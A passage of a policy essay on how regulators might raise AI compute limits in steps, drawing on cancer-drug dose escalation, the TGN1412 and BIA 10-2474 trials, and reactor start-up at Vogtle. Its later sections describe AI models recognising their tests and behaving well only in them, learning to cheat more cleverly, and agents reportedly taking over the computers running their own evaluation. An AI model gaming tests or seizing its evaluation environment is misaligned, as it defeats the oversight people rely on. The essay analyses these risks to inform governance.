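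The threshold comes from an illustration. The forecasters suppose that AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. They suppose that a risk limit could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an equal and independent risk p, then

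1 − (1 − p)^54 = 0.40

and p is 0.94 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month. The same calculation for the 75 percent case gives 2.5 percent a month.

The limit applies to each company separately, so three companies at the limit would together create a risk of about 30 percent a year. It also doesn't cap cumulative risk. If it stretched the 18 months to 30 and every company used its full allowance, the total risk would reach 60 percent, well above the intended 40 percent. The forecasters acknowledge that their threshold of 1 percent a month is enormously high by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and the threshold is about 14,000 times that rate per hour.

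The result also depends on who the assessors are. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.3, 1 and 3 percent. The average is 1.4 percent, and the company is breaking the rule. If the most worried assessor is replaced by one who says 1.5 percent, the average falls to 0.93 percent, and the company is following the rule. No one can learn from experience which panel was right, because a single failure would be irreversible. Assessors have little practice at making such estimates, and the METR risk report that the forecasters cite contains no numerical ones.

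The forecasters still consider a well-run version ideal, because a company could lower its score by using safer but less efficient algorithms, or by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, as well as by slowing down. However, the forecasters expect companies to pressure the assessors, and they worry that the rule would do little to encourage long-term alignment research. They would therefore start with limits on compute, which leave less room for judgement.

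### A larger allowance for a safety case

Calero would also give a company a larger cap on research compute in return for evidence, but a company without evidence loses less under this proposal. The company's safety case has to show that it can manage faster growth in capability. If nobody reads the application, the old cap stays in force and the company can continue its research within it.

Calero doubts that regulators could agree on what counts as safe enough, and he prefers a general slowdown partly because it avoids that dispute. Under his bonus, regulators would face the dispute again, but only over the extra allowance. A mistake would also matter less. Wrongly approving a 20 percent larger cap would give the company 0.08 OOM more research compute, whereas wrongly lifting a ceiling could let it train a model several times larger than any before.

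### What would count as enough evidence?

OpenAI's example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, would be hard to turn into a test. A regulator would have to specify which misbehaviour the new monitor must catch, how reliably and in what situations. Suppose the regulator lets it miss at most 1 percent of cases. Testers could plant misbehaviour and check whether the monitor finds it. They would need about 300 planted cases without a miss to be 95 percent confident that it meets the limit (0.99^300 is about 5 percent). A limit of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. The result would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought to plant, in models that may recognise they are being tested.

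Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic's policy now treats the threshold as crossed if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is about twofold, almost exactly at the doubling threshold, and its range includes values on both sides.

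Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety and third parties to judge it. Mowshowitz asks who would decide whether these arguments are good enough, and thinks a developer that wanted to game them could easily do so. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it.

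Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended starting with imprecise rules. He thought a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early and keep improving them. He suggested that critics ask less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in under three years, which meets his test of frequent revision. But frequent revision also lets a company loosen a rule just as it begins to constrain the company, so the case for revising often better supports letting a regulator revise the evidence standard than leaving it to developers.

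### Who updates the number?

Existing laws mostly leave a compute threshold unchanged until an official acts. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and is expected to take account of better algorithms. America's revoked executive order required the commerce secretary to update its threshold regularly, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given that job to a new state division. None of the three set a schedule of future values.

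If regulators leave a reporting threshold unchanged, it covers more models each year as training runs grow. An unchanged ceiling on training compute becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models within the same legal limit.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes ways to update thresholds faster. Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into force before taking public comments. It could also require reviews at fixed intervals. In a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline.

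A deadline would also help with an evidence rule's tendency never to raise the ceiling. The ceiling would stay in place by default, but the regulator would have to accept or reject a developer's evidence by a fixed date and publish its reasons, so neglect could not turn a temporary limit into a permanent ban. The right default depends on which error people can undo. A regulator can raise a ceiling late, but it cannot take back a model trained because the ceiling rose too early. This favours requiring evidence for any step that might cause irreversible harm. For small steps far from that danger, a schedule with an override is probably good enough and takes the regulator much less work.

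## What do drug trials and reactor start-ups show about raising a limit in steps?

Doctors testing a new drug and engineers starting a new reactor both raise a limit in steps without being sure the next step is safe. Both fields have written rules for when to go up, wait or stop, and both have had failures that showed what the rules were missing.

### How a drug trial raises the dose

The first trial of a cancer drug usually looks for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Doctors choose a series of doses in advance and start with the lowest. The traditional method, called the 3+3 design, works as follows:

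1. Three patients receive the dose, and doctors watch them for a fixed time, usually three or four weeks.
2. If none of them suffers serious harm, the next three patients get the next dose up.
3. If one of the three is harmed, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up only if all three of them are unharmed.
4. If two or more patients are harmed at one dose, the trial stops and recommends the dose below.

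Suppose a dose seriously harms a fraction p of patients. The trial goes past it if nobody in the first group is harmed, or if exactly one is harmed and nobody in the second group is:

chance of going up = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

For a dose that harms 30 percent of patients, the chance that the trial goes on to give more patients an even higher dose is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49 percent.

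| Share of patients the dose harms | Chance that the trial goes up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The design makes the opposite mistake, stopping too low, even more often. Suppose five doses harm 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of patients, and doctors want the one that harms 30 percent. The trial has to clear every lower dose first, and bad luck can stop it at any of them. It recommends the right dose about 26 percent of the time, a lower dose or none at all 69 percent of the time, and the highest dose 5 percent of the time. A ceiling on AI that rises in many small steps would have the same problem if each step depended on a noisy test.

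### Learning from every patient

The 3+3 design looks only at the current dose and ignores what earlier patients showed. In 1990 the statisticians John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed an alternative, the continual reassessment method. Doctors begin by guessing the share of patients that each dose will harm. A simple version then assumes that

true share harmed at dose i = sᵢ^θ

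where sᵢ is the guess for dose i and θ is an unknown number that is the same for every dose. If θ is 1, the guesses are right. If it is below 1, the drug is more dangerous than doctors thought. After each group of patients, the method updates the probability of each value of θ, recalculates the risk at every dose and gives the next patients the dose closest to the target.

Suppose the guesses are the five percentages above, the target is 30 percent, θ is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, and three patients receive the third dose. To keep the arithmetic short, the table leaves out patients treated at lower doses, whom a real trial would include.

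| Patients harmed out of three | Estimated risk at dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 14% | 21% | 38% | 4 |
| One | 19% | 29% | 39% | 56% | 3 again |
| Two | 26% | 39% | 49% | 66% | 2 |

In the first row, dose 5 is slightly closer to the target than dose 4, so the original method would skip a step. Doctors worried about such jumps and about starting trials at a high dose based on the model. In 1995, Steven Goodman, Marianna Zahurak and Steven Piantadosi addressed these concerns with a version that treats several patients at a time and never raises the dose by more than one level at a time. In their simulations, it caused 20 to 35 percent fewer harmful reactions than the original and was about as accurate.

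In simulated trials, where the drugs' true risks are known, the continual reassessment method usually finds the right dose more often than the 3+3 design and gives fewer patients a dose too low to help them. But doctors were slow to adopt it. André Rogatko and colleagues reviewed 1,235 cancer trials reported between 1991 and 2006 and found that only 20 used one of the newer statistical designs. A doctor can apply the 3+3 rule without a computer and explain it easily to an ethics committee. The same preference for rules that anyone can check may favour compute caps over estimates of risk.

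An AI regulator could copy the method's main idea by revising its estimate of danger at every level after each new model, including levels developers have already passed. But the method relies on observed harm, and its target in this example is a dose that harms three patients in ten. A regulator that wants no catastrophes would have to learn from failed tests and near misses instead.

### Six volunteers in one morning

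On 13 March 2006, a trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412 to people for the first time. The drug was an antibody that activated immune cells, and its German developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Of the eight healthy volunteers, six received the drug and two received a placebo, with about ten minutes between doses.

Within 90 minutes of their doses, all six had a violent immune reaction. Within a day they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All of them survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

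The first dose had looked extremely cautious because it was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. But monkeys' immune cells responded differently from human ones, so the animal tests could not show the danger. Later calculations suggested that the dose was enough to occupy about 90 percent of the drug's targets in the human body. Because the first dose was already dangerous, smaller increases afterwards would not have helped.

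If the doctors had waited two hours after giving the drug to the first person, they would have seen the reaction before giving it to anyone else. A 2007 European Medicines Agency guideline told companies to give the first doses to one person at a time, with enough time in between to notice a reaction. The right wait depends on how quickly each drug acts, so the guideline did not set one interval for all drugs. For drugs with uncertain risks, it also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount expected to have an effect in humans, and not only on the doses animals had survived.

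A trial in Rennes, France, showed in January 2016 that a cautious first dose was not enough either. Volunteers were taking the drug BIA 10-2474 every day, and earlier groups had taken lower doses without serious harm. One man in the highest-dose group went to hospital on the evening of his fifth day. The next morning, staff gave the rest of his group another dose. The hospitalized man died a week later, and several of the others had neurological symptoms. The European agency revised its guideline in 2017, adding detail on stopping rules and on reviewing results before each increase.

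The TGN1412 trial harmed volunteers within an hour and a half, while the BIA 10-2474 trial did so only after days of repeated doses. Doctors therefore have to wait long enough to see the slowest harm they have reason to expect, and a harm that nobody expects can still appear after the wait is over.

### Bringing a reactor to full power

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction in which neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons. When each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last, the reactor is critical and its power stays steady. Operators control the reaction partly with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

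The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American reactors. Its *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes how an operator should bring a new reactor to full power, though operators may use other methods if they can justify them.

A reactor's first approach to criticality has a speed limit. Operators keep the reactor's period, the time its power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, at about 30 seconds or longer. At that limit, power grows about 7.4-fold a minute, or 0.87 orders of magnitude. Operators also predict the control-rod positions at which the reactor will become critical and decide beforehand what to do if the prediction is wrong.

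The operator then runs tests at less than 5 percent of full power. Once it has approved the results, it raises the power in stages. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in the United States, the NRC recommends hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent, at a minimum. At each one, the power stays level until people designated by the operator have evaluated the test results and approved the next increase.

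| Power level | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| Every plateau and full power | How the chain reaction responds to a change in power; how heat is spread through the core; whether the control-room computer shows correct readings |
| 25% | Whether the steam valves open and close in time |
| 50% | How the core behaves with one control rod fully inserted; radiation levels around the plant |
| 75 to 85% | Whether operators can control swings in xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons |
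| 100% | How the plant responds when the turbine stops or the grid suddenly takes no power |

Engineers compare each measurement with a prediction. The NRC wants predictions based on the plant's real condition rather than the pessimistic assumptions engineers use to study accidents. A pessimistic prediction would be too easy to satisfy, so meeting it would be little evidence that the engineers understood the plant. Where practical, tests should also last long enough for equipment to settle at its normal temperatures and pressures, so the length of the wait depends on the equipment.

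The order of the tests should also ensure that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. For example, the operator would check that it can shut the reactor down at low power before relying on the shutdown system at high power. According to the NRC, faults found early are also easier to fix, because a reactor that has run only briefly at low power contains less radioactive material.

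### Vogtle units 3 and 4

The most recent American examples are two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First critical | 6 March 2023 | 14 February 2024 |
| Connected to the grid | 1 April 2023 | 1 March 2024 |
| In commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 |
| Days from first critical to commercial operation | 147 | 75 |

Operators tested Vogtle Unit 3 at 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent power. Southern Company announced full power on 29 May in *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output for the first time* (2023), and still expected the unit to enter service in June. According to the NRC's inspection report for April to June, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 3* (2023), operators deliberately cut off outside power at the 25 and 50 percent plateaus, practised shutting the reactor down from outside the main control room,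 and tripped the plant from full power. The inspectors found no significant problems.

On 9 July, after a planned maintenance outage, the reactor shut down automatically. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* (2023) records that it was at 45 percent power during testing when falling voltage reduced the flow of coolant, triggering its protection system. The operator notified the NRC about three and a half hours later, and the unit entered service 22 days after the shutdown. The reactor had already reached full power six weeks before the shutdown, so reaching a high level did not rule out problems at a lower one.

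In early February 2024, the owner of unit 4 reported that vibrating pipes in the cooling system had delayed that reactor's start-up too. Even so, unit 4 went from first criticality to commercial operation in about half the time unit 3 had needed, because it was a copy of a reactor the same organisation had just tested. Frontier AI developers rarely get this benefit, since each new model is meant to do things the last one could not.

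### Who allows the next step?

At Vogtle, the company that ran the reactor also decided when to move past each hold point. The NRC had made its main decision earlier, in August 2022, when it allowed the company to load fuel into unit 3. During the start-up, NRC inspectors watched some tests and reviewed the results of others. The NRC instructs inspectors to examine at least four start-up test procedures for reactors of this design, and to check that the plant's managers and, where required, a safety committee approved them. Drug trials divide the work similarly. A regulator and an ethics committee approve the plan, and a group that often includes the drug company and the trial's doctors decides whether to raise the dose.

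Both fields therefore have an outsider approve the plan, including the conditions for stopping, before the first step, rather than relying on one to approve every step. The outsider can also halt the work later. This oversight is much easier when the conditions are written precisely.

| | Drug trial | Reactor start-up | Anthropic's measures of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each step | Set in the trial plan | About a quarter of full power | No limit |
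| Wait before the next step | Long enough to see expected reactions | Until the tests are complete | 14 days before a new model helps with capabilities research |
| Stopping rule | Number of patients harmed | Readings outside set limits | The company's judgement |
| Who approved the plan | Regulator and ethics committee | NRC | The company |
| Who allows the next step | Review group named in the plan | Operator's designated staff | The company |

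Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei's proposed law, which includes the power to block a model's release or training, would give outsiders a more direct role than the NRC has at a reactor's hold points.

### Amodei's control rod

Amodei uses a reactor metaphor for the waiting period. Gould and Bostock quote him calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Parekh illustrated his article with an animation of Amodei lowering control rods into that loop.

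A waiting period provides less control than the comparison to a control rod suggests. A control rod absorbs neutrons, which makes the next generation of neutrons smaller. With enough rods in the core, each generation is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. A waiting period puts more time between generations of AI models but doesn't reduce how much each one improves on the last. If each model makes the next one better, capability keeps growing, only more slowly.

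Another part of reactor physics is a closer match. When atoms split, more than 99 percent of the neutrons appear at once. The rest appear seconds later, and these delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable. Suppose each generation of neutrons is 0.1 percent larger than the last. If all the neutrons appeared at once, a generation would last about a ten-thousandth of a second, and power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second. With the delayed neutrons, the average generation lasts about a tenth of a second, and power rises about 1 percent a second, which gives operators time to act.

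Delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction only while the reaction depends on them. If prompt neutrons can sustain it alone, power rises too fast for any operator to control. A waiting period has a similar weakness, because it slows AI research only to the extent that the research depends on the newest model, and researchers can keep using the previous one. A cap on research compute is more like a control rod, because it reduces how much each generation improves on the last.

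Modern water-cooled reactors also have a brake that AI may lack, because engineers design them so that the reaction weakens as the power rises. Operators measure this effect at every plateau. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 could do the reverse at low power, when extra steam in the core strengthened the reaction. The accident happened during a safety test that operators ran at less than a third of the planned power, with some protective systems switched off. So a lower level is not always safer, and a test can itself cause an accident. AI that speeds up its own development would behave more like the Chernobyl reactor than like Vogtle unless research gets harder fast enough to slow it down.

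### An unknown top and a hidden edge

The operators at Vogtle knew the reactor's full power from its design. Each plateau was a fraction of that figure, and engineers had calculated how the plant should behave at each one. AI has no equivalent figure, and developers can't reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have. Without a prediction to compare it with, an inspector can't tell whether a result is unexpected.

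A regulator could still borrow part of the reactor method by requiring a developer to write down the test scores it expects before training a larger model. If the model did much better or worse, the regulator would not let the developer move to the next level. A large miss would show that the developer had misunderstood the model, even if the model passed every safety test. This method would miss abilities that nobody thought to test for.

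For the case where nobody knows the limit, Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50, then revised that to 85 after the November essay, but he thinks the driver has to stop.

Dose escalation works if mild harm usually appears before severe harm, as it does with most cancer drugs, because small steps and careful watching then provide a warning. If severe harm can arrive without milder harm first, the last safe step looks just like the one before it. The TGN1412 trial was closer to this second case, because it went from no human experience with the drug to six critically ill people in a single step. Nobody has shown which kind of danger AI presents, and the answer may be different for cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control.

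### When the patient can hide the symptoms

Patients sometimes play down their side effects to stay in a trial, but they cannot make a blood test look normal. An AI model might be able to make its own test results look safe. Christiano (2026) argues in the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that training produces models that aim for high scores, and that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating. If a developer responds to every bad test result by training against it, later results may improve without the model becoming any safer.

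Suppose a model misbehaves dangerously in 30 percent of real situations, but recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Testers then see misbehaviour 15 percent of the time, which raises the chance that a 3+3 rule lets the developer go up a step from 49 percent to 81 percent. Running more tests would only make the testers more certain of the wrong figure, and a continual reassessment would fit its whole curve to that figure.

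In other ways AI is easier to test than a drug. Testers can copy a model and run it thousands of times, while a dose group has three to six people. If six patients take a drug without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers can also run the same model again from the same starting point, which doctors can't do with a patient.

But testing one copy at a time, even over many runs, can miss what happens when copies work together. Giving a drug to one volunteer first is useful because that person's reaction helps predict the next person's. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, as Christiano's lectures describe it, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. A trial with a single agent might not have revealed this behavior. An AI version of staggered dosing would also have to increase the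 number of agents in steps and wait at each one.

People outside a trial are also at less risk from a bad dose than from a bad AI model, because a drug harms those who take it, and they have agreed to the risk. *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examined whether governments could license advanced AI as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs. It argued that the fit was weak in several places, partly because harm from AI could spread from one user to others, and partly because a changing AI system is harder to define as a product than a pill is. Doctors can stop giving a drug, and a reactor can shut itself down within seconds, but stopping a test doesn't stop a dangerous model that has already copied itself elsewhere or been stolen.
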